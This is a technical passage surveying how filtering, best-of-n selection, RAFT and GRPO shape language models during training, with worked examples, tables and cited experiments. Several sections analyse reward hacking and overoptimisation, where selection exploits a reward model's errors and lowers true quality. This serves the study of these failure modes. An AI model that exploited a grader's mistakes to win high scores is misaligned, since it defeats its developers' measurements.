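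The result of repeated filtering depends heavily on whether the grader's errors are random or consistent. The earlier grader passes 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, so when one output in twenty was good, about 68% of the first round's survivors were bad. If the errors are independent from round to round, every bad output has a q of 0.1, and the bad share drops to 19% after the second round and 2.5% after the third. If the grader instead makes the same mistake about the same output every time, the bad outputs that survived the first round have a q of 1, so they pass every later round and the bad share stays at 68%.

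Progress is slow when pass probabilities are close together. Russo considers two options that succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. One round of conditioning on success raises the better option's share from 50% to 50.5%, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. By the formula above, its share reaches 88% after 100 rounds and 99% after 230. Russo proves that the relative improvement in mean pass probability from one exact round equals the variance of the pass probabilities divided by the square of their mean. In the table's first round, the variance is 0.0225 and the mean is 0.75, so the mean rises by 4%, from 0.750 to 0.780. In Russo's example, it rises by 0.01%.

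*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* proves that the process ends at the best outputs the starting policy could produce at all. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) had already proved much the same for repeated imitation weighted by reward, provided the policy can represent any distribution. In theory, if the 0.9 answer starts at one in a million, it draws level with the 0.6 answer after only about 34 rounds. But this assumes unlimited samples. A developer who draws a thousand outputs will almost certainly not see that answer, so training cannot reinforce it.

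When an agent takes many steps, some of the noise comes from its environment. For example, a web search may fail for reasons unrelated to how the agent phrased it. Selecting successful runs therefore selects partly for luck, and Russo notes that the retrained policy can copy the actions in those runs but not the luck. For such agents, the power q(y)ᵏ becomes a product of k different numbers, one per round of filtering, because an early step becomes more valuable as the later steps improve.

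### Standards that rise with the model

A fixed threshold stops selecting among a model's outputs once they all pass. Suppose a model's scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If one round of training exactly reproduces the distribution of outputs that pass a threshold of 0.5, the new scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the filter removes nothing. If the developers then raise the threshold to 0.75, half of the outputs fail again.

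If learning is exact, the intermediate threshold doesn't change the result, since a single round at 0.75 would have produced the same policy. Filtering in several rounds does require fewer samples. Training directly on the top 1 in 1,024 outputs takes about 1,024 samples per survivor, while ten rounds that each keep the better half produce the same policy with two samples per survivor in each round.

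A relative cut raises the standard automatically as the model improves. An output that beat the others in its group in the first round may lose to those that the retrained model writes in the fifth, although its score hasn't changed. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this for image generators. Services such as Midjourney show a user four versions of an image, the user picks one, and the picks can become training data for the next generator. They assume that the user picks each image with probability proportional to eʳ, where r is its reward, so better images win more often but not always.

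Each round provably raises the average of eʳ by an amount proportional to its variance, so the average keeps rising as long as some outputs score better than others. In the limit, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to one another as in the starting model. One exact round with a threshold set at that highest reward would give the same distribution, but this requires knowing the highest reward in advance and drawing enough samples to reach it. With many versions to pick from, t rounds of picking also give the same policy as maximising the reward with a KL penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the starting model, so more rounds have the same effect as a weaker penalty.

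A filter can combine a fixed standard with a rising one. In EvolveSearch, the correctness rule stops affecting selection once every answer is correct, but the preference for more tool calls continues to affect it because that preference has no upper limit.

Mixing the original data into every round limits the drift. In the example with pass probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, if half of each round's training set comes from the original even split, the better answer settles at 59% instead of approaching 100%. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that the average reward still rises above its starting level while the KL divergence from the reference distribution stays bounded.

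Developers don't always tighten the filter as a model improves. In *B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a program chose the filter's threshold and the sampling temperature (how random each token choice is) before each of nine rounds. It looked for settings that would produce many different correct solutions per problem and few wrong ones. After the first round it relaxed the threshold from 0 to −0.1 and kept it there, but it raised the temperature from 0.5 to about 1.1. The model reached 27.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 23.2% under fixed settings. By the later rounds the solutions lacked variety, and a stricter filter would have reduced it further.

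### Covering every passing output or settling on a few

Fine-tuning on survivors and REINFORCE begin to differ after the first training step. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference through the two directions of KL divergence, whose value depends on which distribution comes first.

The forward divergence between the target p and the model π, KL(p‖π), averages log(p/π) over outputs drawn from the target. It is large when the model almost never produces something the target produces often, so a model with a low forward divergence has to cover everything in the target. The reverse divergence, KL(π‖p), averages log(π/p) over the model's own outputs. It is large when the model produces something the target rarely produces, but it only lightly penalises leaving out things the target does produce.

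Fitting a model to the starting model's outputs that pass the filter minimises the forward KL divergence from the filtered starting model. Maximising a pass/fail reward with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL divergence from a softened version of that filtered model, in which failing outputs keep a little probability. That probability shrinks towards zero as the penalty weakens, so with a weak penalty the two optima differ much only when the model cannot match the target, the case Dymetman warned about.

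Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate this with three outputs, A, B and C, of which only B fails. The starting model produces them almost equally often, so the filtered model produces A and C half the time each. The table compares three policies on both objectives, with a penalty weight of 0.1 in the second.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Pass rate | Forward divergence from filtered model (lower is better) | Reward minus KL penalty (higher is better) |
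|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 (unchanged) | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 0.01, 0.10, 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.67 | 0.83 |

If these were the only policies available, fitting to survivors would leave the model unchanged, and a third of its outputs would still fail. Maximising penalised reward would select the policy that produces A 80% of the time.

Language models plausibly face this kind of restriction. Dymetman notes that a model can memorise one correct answer by giving high probability to one token at each position. Matching the proportions of all the correct answers is harder, because it requires the right probabilities wherever two answers diverge. Dymetman tests the effect on strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, where a string passes if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 strings pass, and the starting model passes about 35% of the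 time. The policy in training conditions each symbol only on the previous one, so it cannot use the first symbol when it generates the last.

Fitting this policy to the filtered model raises the pass rate only to about 39%, but keeps the output varied. Maximising reward puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 when the penalty weight is 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone when it is 0.1. Dymetman also tried a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly, but gradient training with a weak penalty still collapsed onto a few strings. Starting from a solution found with a stronger penalty reduced the collapse.

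The wide coverage applies to a single round of filtering, or to repeated training on survivors from the original model. If the restricted policy instead writes the strings for each new round, and the developers filter and fit again, its pass rate can't fall, because this is expectation-maximisation on the pass rate. But a policy that looks back one symbol and always passes can produce at most three of the nine passing strings, because each middle symbol can lead to only one final symbol. So repeated filtering can also narrow a limited model, even though each round covers its own survivors as well as it can.

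### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the two directions on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used about 10,000 solvable problems, setting aside 200 for testing. An output scored 1 if Lean accepted its proof and 0 otherwise. Every method trained for 200 steps, with 512 outputs per step.

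Their own method, α-DPG, uses a setting α to move the objective from the forward divergence (α = 0) to the reverse (α close to 1). It weights each passing output by comparing its probability under the filtered starting model with its probability under the current policy. At α = 0, a passing output that has become rarer under the policy than under the filtered model gets a proportionally larger weight, up to a limit. Near α = 1, all passing outputs get almost the same weight, as in REINFORCE. The baselines included GRPO with no KL penalty and with a strong one (weight 0.1). The team measured the chance of finding a proof in one attempt and in 256 attempts.

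| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, strong penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 (forward) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 (near reverse) | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO raised the single-attempt score by almost 15 points, but with 16 attempts per problem the starting model scored higher. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof sixteen times. GRPO made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but occasionally the GRPO model failed in all 256 attempts at a problem that the starting model had solved. With α = 0.25, this happened on only three problems.

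The test set has 200 problems, so half a percentage point is one problem. At 256 attempts, the forward setting solved 14 more problems than GRPO without a penalty, but only three more than the starting model. The experiment is good evidence that pass/fail reinforcement learning without a penalty loses solutions, and weaker evidence that forward training finds new ones. GRPO with a strong penalty came within two problems of the forward setting at 256 attempts, with similar single-attempt accuracy.

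How well a penalty preserves variety depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares penalties of several strengths with a method that stores correct solutions found during training and rehearses them. On a task called PantryPlan, where the starting model's solutions were already varied, the strongest penalty kept more variety than rehearsal and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts (82.5% against 79.7%). On a mathematics task, the same penalty cut the share solved to 20.7%, against 81.6% with rehearsal. Forward KL is also not always better than reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better as a penalty on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more varied than the problems required. That penalty tied the policy to an unfiltered reference model, including its failures, so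 the result doesn't directly apply to fitting to survivors.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes forward training as impractical because it requires samples from the target distribution. With a pass/fail filter, rejection sampling can supply those samples, but each one takes about 2 outputs on average at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 1,000 at 0.001. α-DPG needs fewer outputs because it reweights those from the current policy, which passes more often than the starting model.

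Kruszewski and colleagues did not run plain filtering in the Lean experiment, but Zeng and colleagues ran it on mathematics with Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They ran nine rounds, each starting from the latest model, with 32 attempts per training problem, and kept every solution with a correct answer. Single-attempt accuracy on MATH was 23.0%, against 17.0% for the same model fine-tuned only on the dataset's own solutions. Coverage, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, was lower, at 57.2% against 60.8%. Two other filtering schedules had coverage of 60.0% and 63.4%, so the loss depended on how the team ran the rounds.

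## What does best-of-n select for?

Under best-of-n, an output's chance of surviving depends on what else the model happened to write for the same prompt.

### The distribution of the winner

Let F(s) be the probability that one sampled output scores s or less. The best of n independent samples scores s or less only if all n do, which has probability F(s)ⁿ. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single output scores above 0.9 10% of the time, and the best of four does so 34% of the time.

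The same reasoning gives the probability of each particular output. Write F(y) for the probability that a sample ranks no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) for the probability that it ranks strictly lower. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, best-of-n produces y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

One of their examples has three possible outputs with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. Best-of-4 changes these to 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008, 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.648 and 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.344.

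A language model usually has a vast number of possible outputs, each improbable, so the formula simplifies. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of y by about n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of the model's outputs that rank below y. With n = 8, the best output becomes eight times as likely and the median output a sixteenth as likely. Only outputs above about the 74th percentile become more likely.

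These formulas depend on the scores only through their ranking, so any rescaling that keeps the order picks the same winner, even if it widens the gaps between the top scores. RAFT's insensitivity to the absolute size of rewards is therefore a general property of best-of-n selection.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) expresses best-of-n as ordinary reward maximisation. Best-of-n gives the same policy as maximising the logarithm of an output's percentile, with a KL penalty of weight 1/(n−1), so sampling more outputs weakens the penalty. The logarithm rises by 0.69 between the 1st and 2nd percentiles but by only 0.01 between the 98th and 99th, so this reward mostly discourages bad outputs. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes it harder to hack than an ordinary reward.

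### Win rate and distance from the starting model

If there are no ties, the best of n outputs beats a fresh sample from the same model with probability n/(n+1). The fresh sample wins only if it is the best of all n + 1 outputs, and each output is equally likely to be the best.

When outputs rarely repeat, the KL divergence from the starting model is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winners, which equals log n + (n−1) times the average of log u. The average of log u over winners is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

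| n | Chance of beating a fresh sample | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 89% | 1.20 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 512 | 99.8% | 5.24 |

Many papers used this KL formula as if it were exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In the three-output example, the middle output fills the band from the 30th to the 90th percentile. Winners come more often from the top of that band than from the bottom, and the formula counts this as divergence from the starting model even though the text is the same throughout the band. At n = 4, the true divergence is 0.45 nats instead of 0.64, and the win rate, with ties counted as half, is 72% instead of 80%. As n increases, the formula's value grows without limit, but the true divergence can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, because the best output started with a probability of 0.1.

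The gap is small when the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates, as with an essay or a long solution. It can be large for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

Best-of-n moves the model less than a threshold does for the same win rate. A threshold that passes the best 40% of outputs beats a fresh sample 80% of the time, as best-of-4 does, but its KL divergence is higher, at log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. The threshold needs fewer samples, an average of 2.5 per passing output compared with four for best-of-4.

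With pass/fail scores, all passing outputs tie for the top score, and best-of-n picks one of them at random. Raising n then only raises the chance that at least one output passes. If none does, plain best-of-n keeps a failing output, so developers also need a threshold.

### Safe outputs and gambles

Suppose half of a model's outputs take a safe approach that always scores 0.6. The other half are gambles, such as confident guesses at facts the model can't check, and each scores 0.9 with probability 0.3 and 0.1 otherwise. The safe approach is better on average, since a gamble averages 0.34. Training can change how often the model gambles, but it can't make the gambles succeed more often.

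The table shows what one round of exact learning does under four rules. Before training, the average score is 0.47.

| Rule | Safe share after training | Average score of the kept outputs | Average score of the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep each output with probability equal to its score | 64% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 77% | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.34 |
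| Best-of-8 | 27% | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The first rule, Russo's random filter, favours the approach with the higher average score, which is 0.6 for the safe approach and 0.34 for a gamble. A threshold favours the approach with the higher chance of passing. At a threshold of 0.5, the safe approach always passes and a gamble passes 30% of the time. At 0.8, only a gamble can pass. If gambles succeeded 70% of the time, they would average 0.66 and be the better choice, but a threshold of 0.5 would still favour the safe approach.

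Best-of-8 selects a safe output only if at least one of the eight samples is safe and none is a successful gamble, which has a probability of 0.85⁸ − 0.35⁸, or 27%. The retrained model scores worse than the original, although the outputs it trained on averaged 0.82, partly through luck. A developer who looked only at the training set would see a large improvement.

Best-of-n selects by rank, so the margin by which the top output wins makes no difference. If a successful gamble scored 0.61 instead of 0.9, best-of-8 would still cut the share of safe outputs to 27%, whereas keeping outputs in proportion to their scores would raise it to 70%.

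The number of samples determines whether best-of-n favours safe or risky outputs. If half of a model's outputs are safe and half are gambles, and a safe output beats a single gamble 70% of the time, best-of-2 raises the safe share from 50% to 60%. Best-of-4 leaves it almost unchanged at 51%. With sixteen samples, at least one gamble nearly always succeeds, and the safe share falls to 7%. A developer who raises n to get better training data therefore also selects more strongly for high-variance outputs.

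### Exploiting the reward model's errors

A gamble that succeeds deserves its high score. But a reward model can also give a high score by mistake, and best-of-n favours these mistakes because they rank near the top. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives its highest scores to one output in a thousand. Best-of-8 then picks one of these flawed outputs 0.8% of the time, best-of-64 6% of the time and best-of-512 40% of the time. Economists call the general effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

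Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they selected outputs by proxy score and recorded the gold scores of the selected outputs.

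The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for best-of-n was

gold reward = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

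Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n, in KL divergence, for the same gain or loss. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted gold scores against proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much two different methods have optimised.

Random error alone can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the output with the highest proxy score out of eight is then 2.01 gold-score standard deviations above the mean on the proxy score, but only 1.01 above it on the gold score. Selecting by the gold score itself would give 1.42. The noise reduces the gain from selection, but choosing from more outputs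 still raises the expected gold score. For the gold score to fall, the errors must be larger or more frequent among the outputs with the highest proxy scores, as they are when the reward model wasn't trained on anything like those outputs.

A later paper, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), analyses the trade-off for a given reward model. It bounds the shortfall from a good comparison policy by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because more samples are more likely to include a good output. The second is √(n·ε²), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on ordinary outputs, and it grows with n. The paper also constructs cases in which the shortfall does grow this way. Even with the best choice of n, the shortfall can be as large as ε^(2/3), ignoring constants, whereas a rule that penalises concentrating on outputs the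 starting model rarely writes achieves ε. With ε = 0.01, that is about 0.05 against 0.01.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring the error this way. Doubling a reward model's scores can greatly change its squared error without changing which outputs best-of-n picks. They instead count how often the reward model misorders a pair of ordinary outputs, and judge the policy by its win rate rather than its average reward. On these measures, no method does better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. The disagreement is about what to measure, and both analyses find that too large an n does harm.

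Average quality can change direction more than once as n grows, which makes n harder to choose. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) states that true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once, but this needs a condition on how true quality varies with the proxy score. Suppose quality is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The selected output's average quality is 0.10 at n = 1, 0.11 at n = 2, 0.015 at n = 10 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The paper's claim does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which is plausible for a reward model that fails only at the extreme.

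Khalaf and colleagues also tested how small the faulty region can be. They took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy agree with the true reward except at the top of its range, where they reversed the relationship. When only the top 5% were faulty, a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring output beat best-of-n by 10% once n reached about 50. At n = 14, the best-of-n winner is already more likely than not to come from the top 5%.

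In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), the true reward is whether an answer is correct. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered each question up to 512 times, and a reward model chose one of the answers. The table compares the highest accuracy at any n with the accuracy at n = 512. The second method subtracts a penalty for outputs unlike the model's typical ones. The team trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical outputs, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an output was atypical.

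| Questions | Reward model: peak | At n = 512 | With penalty: peak | At n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The team trained the small network only on GSM8K, and the penalty helped least on the other two sets. On those sets, choosing by the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward model. It reached 22.1% on BBH-Hard at n = 512, where the reward model's ranking was worse than no ranking.

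The useful amount of selection with a reward model depends on the model's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward is at most proportional to √min(K, log M), ignoring constants, where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once K passes about log M, further selection can't help and may hurt. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n − 1, the useful n grows about in proportion to the number of comparisons. The bound on the gain grows far more slowly, rising by about 12% when the number of comparisons goes from 10,000 to 100,000, if all the comparisons are relevant to the prompt.

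The experiment testing the law used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, and log M explained 99.0%. The experiment therefore shows that the returns to data diminish steeply, but it doesn't determine the exact curve.

All these experiments used best-of-n to choose an output, and none trained a model on the winners.

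### Distilling the winner and repeating

Training on the winners is called distillation, and it teaches the model to write in one attempt what best-of-n would have picked from n. In the gamble example, best-of-8 at the moment of use averages 0.82 because it selects after the gambles have succeeded or failed. That advantage doesn't carry over to the distilled model, which has only learned to gamble more often and averages 0.41.

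The distillation method also matters when scores involve luck. Sessa and colleagues combine fine-tuning on winners with a policy gradient on the logarithm of the percentile. The two have the same optimum if every output has a fixed score. In the gamble example, however, the policy gradient reduces gambling, while fine-tuning on the winners of eight increases it. A failed gamble lands at the 35th percentile, which the logarithm penalises heavily, so the average reward is −0.16 for the safe approach and −0.73 for gambling.

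Repeating best-of-n compounds the selection. If the scores are fixed and learning is exact, M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-nᴹ on the original model, so three rounds of best-of-8 match one round of best-of-512. In the example of the reward model with one faulty output in a thousand, those three rounds raise the flawed share to 40%, though each round looks like mild selection. Sessa and colleagues use this compounding by repeatedly distilling best-of-2, which avoids having to choose a large n in advance, though developers who do this still have to decide when to stop.

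This equivalence also fails when scores depend partly on luck. In the gamble example, three rounds of best-of-2 raise the safe share to 78%, because a gamble faces only one rival in each round. One round of best-of-8 lowers it to 27%. Repeated best-of-4 settles at about 55% safe, because whichever approach drops below its share of that mix then wins slightly more often than its current share.

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeated best-of-n with fixed scores converges to an equilibrium of a game between two policies. Each policy's payoff is the average logarithm of the chance that its output matches or beats the other's. As with the image generators trained on users' picks, only outputs with the top score remain, and no other policy can beat the resulting policy more than half the time. Because the grader assigns the scores, the remaining outputs include any error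 that the grader ranks highest. If developers mix some of the original model back in after each round, the process instead reaches an equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty added.

Repeated selection can also damage abilities that the reward model doesn't score. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the same loop as RAFT. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined throughout, while common-sense question answering improved and then declined. Stopping early or penalising changes to the weights reduced the damage but also lowered the reward. Averaging the model's weights from before and after training gave a better trade-off than nearly all the other methods they tried.

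## Does it matter that failed outputs vanish instead of being penalised?

The retrained model produces fewer rejected outputs even though they never reach the training set. The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, so raising the probability of the survivors leaves less for everything else. Methods such as GRPO lower the probability of failures directly by giving them a negative weight.

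Suppose a model has four possible answers to a prompt, A to D, and an adjustable score for each. An answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. The table shows the effect of one training step that reinforces A, and of one step of the same size that penalises C.

| Answer | Correct? | Before | After reinforcing A | After penalising C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 30% | 56% | 44% |
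| B | yes | 10% | 8% | 12% |
| C | no | 50% | 28% | 33% |
| D | no | 10% | 8% | 12% |

Reinforcing A nearly halves the probability of C, which played no part in the step, but it also takes probability from B, which is correct. Penalising C raises the probability of every other answer, including D, which is wrong. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same pattern for single tokens, where a penalty on one token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities.

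### A baseline cancels out on average

A baseline is a number, usually an estimate of the average reward, that a training method subtracts from each reward before using the result to weight an update. If passing outputs get a reward of 1 and failing outputs get 0, a baseline of b gives them weights of 1 − b and −b. Filtering corresponds to b = 0, where failing outputs have no weight.

The choice of b doesn't affect the expected update. Subtracting b from every reward subtracts b times the average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's own outputs, and that average is

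Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one.

For example, on the earlier logistic curve, where one number sets the pass rate, a passing sample has a gradient of +0.75 and a failing one −0.25 when the pass rate is 0.25. Without a baseline, a pass moves the number by 0.75 and a failure doesn't move it, so the average change is 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.25, a pass moves it by 0.5625 and a failure by 0.0625, because a negative weight times a negative gradient is positive. The average is still 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.75, every sample moves the number by exactly 0.1875, so the update has no noise.

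GRPO's baseline, the group mean, includes the output being scored. This multiplies the expected step by 1 − 1/M for M outputs without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. Apart from that weighting, a filter and a penalising method would move the model in the same direction on average if developers drew new outputs for every step. In practice, they draw few outputs and often reuse them.

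### Early luck and old samples

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that a baseline can determine where training ends even when it leaves the average update and the noise unchanged. In one experiment, a policy chose among three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, starting with 88% of its probability on the worst and under 1% on the best. They ran it 15 times with each of several baselines. Two of these produced equally noisy updates because they lay the same distance above and below the value that minimises noise. Every run with the higher one found the best option, but some runs with the lower one settled on the option worth 0.7.

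A low baseline gives a positive weight to almost anything the policy chooses, which makes the policy more likely to choose it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) notes earlier suggestions that reducing it may matter more than reducing noise. Training on filtered outputs commits the model to whatever passes. With a perfect pass/fail grader, the model can't commit to a failure, but it can commit to a mediocre output that passes. The experiment probably overstates the danger for language models, since it used natural policy gradient, which takes much larger steps on rare choices. Chung and colleagues prove that ordinary policy gradient converges to the better option in a two-option problem.

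The cancellation requires outputs from the current policy, so reusing a batch breaks it. Repeated steps on the same surviving outputs shrink as the model nears its fixed target. Repeated penalties on the same failed output have no such end point, because the logarithm of its probability can fall without limit. In the four-answer example, the downward push on C's score starts at 0.5 and grows towards 1 as C becomes rarer. Policy-gradient methods limit this by multiplying each update by the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one (importance sampling) and by cutting off updates whose ratio has moved too far from 1 (clipping).

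### When no output passes

If all of a prompt's outputs fail, a filter leaves that prompt out of the training set. The prompt also has no effect on training under a group-mean baseline, because every reward equals the mean. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO's training as a smooth flow of probability and find that if the model has no chance of answering a prompt correctly, training doesn't change that.

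A policy can also fall into this state after doing well. *Zero Collapse* (2026) describes bidding problems in which a losing bid costs nothing and earns nothing. An oversized update can push most of the policy's bids below the winning threshold, and if every bid in a batch loses, plain REINFORCE makes no update. Baselines can still produce updates in that case, but they may not lead back to profitable bids.

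A reward of −1 for failures produces an update even when every sampled answer fails. The update lowers the probability of the sampled answers and raises the probability of all the others, most of which are presumably also wrong if the model nearly always fails.

### When every output passes

If every output passes, the gradient of the pass rate is zero, and fine-tuning on the survivors changes nothing on average. Any particular sample still moves the model, though. Suppose the model gives two correct answers equally often, and each round it draws eight outputs and learns their proportions exactly. The eight outputs split evenly only 27% of the time. If they split five to three, the next round starts from 62.5% and 37.5%, and the filter does nothing to correct the tilt in later rounds because it passes both answers.

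The chance that two new outputs differ starts at 50% and shrinks on average by an eighth each round, to 13% after ten rounds. With 64 outputs per round instead of 8, it would still be 43%. Eventually one answer takes over, and each answer is equally likely to do so. Rad and colleagues liken this random movement to genetic drift, and find that under gradient training its size is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

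When every output in a group passes, GRPO skips the group, so training on that problem stalls, as *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) points out. A single failure restarts it. In a group of sixteen, GRPO gives that failure a weight of −3.87, whereas a filter discards it and trains on the other fifteen outputs as usual.

GRPO therefore slows the drift but doesn't rule it out. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analyse a policy with several equally good options and one bad one, and conclude that REINFORCE and GRPO both end up concentrating the policy on a single good option. Under REINFORCE, a KL penalty prevents this if training converges.

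While some outputs still fail, GRPO may also systematically favour the more common correct answer. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that when each answer has its own score, as in the table above, GRPO on average widens the gap between a common correct answer and a rare one. In the paper's simulation with three correct outputs, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one of them even when all three started out equally likely. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that GRPO preserves the proportions among correct answers apart from random drift, while STaR concentrates on the most common one.

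The conflict comes from assumptions about how an update changes probabilities. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a flow in which equally rewarded answers grow by equal factors, but they score a STaR answer by its own share of the correct probability, which gives common answers an advantage by assumption. Under exact learning, common answers would have no such advantage, because the probability of every passing answer grows by the same factor. In a real network, answers share weights, which neither model includes.

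### Training on successes alone

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much the negative weights contribute. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct on prompts from a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems, with 1,024 prompts per iteration and four responses to each. A correct answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1. RAFT trained only on the correct responses, and RAFT++ added importance sampling and clipping. They compared these with methods including PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which trains a second network to supply the baseline. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of test problems (Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench), with sixteen attempts at each problem.

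| Training | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

Plain RAFT came within a point of PPO on both models. RAFT++ beat PPO on both and came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on LLaMA. RAFT++ also ignores failures, so most of the gap between plain RAFT and GRPO on Qwen came from how plain RAFT reused its samples. RAFT with importance sampling but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

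RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed at about iteration 100 and GRPO later overtook it. The entropy of its policy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, had dropped much faster than GRPO's, and Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the resulting lack of exploration. As evidence, they report that raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 on the LLaMA model steadied the entropy and improved the later stages of training.

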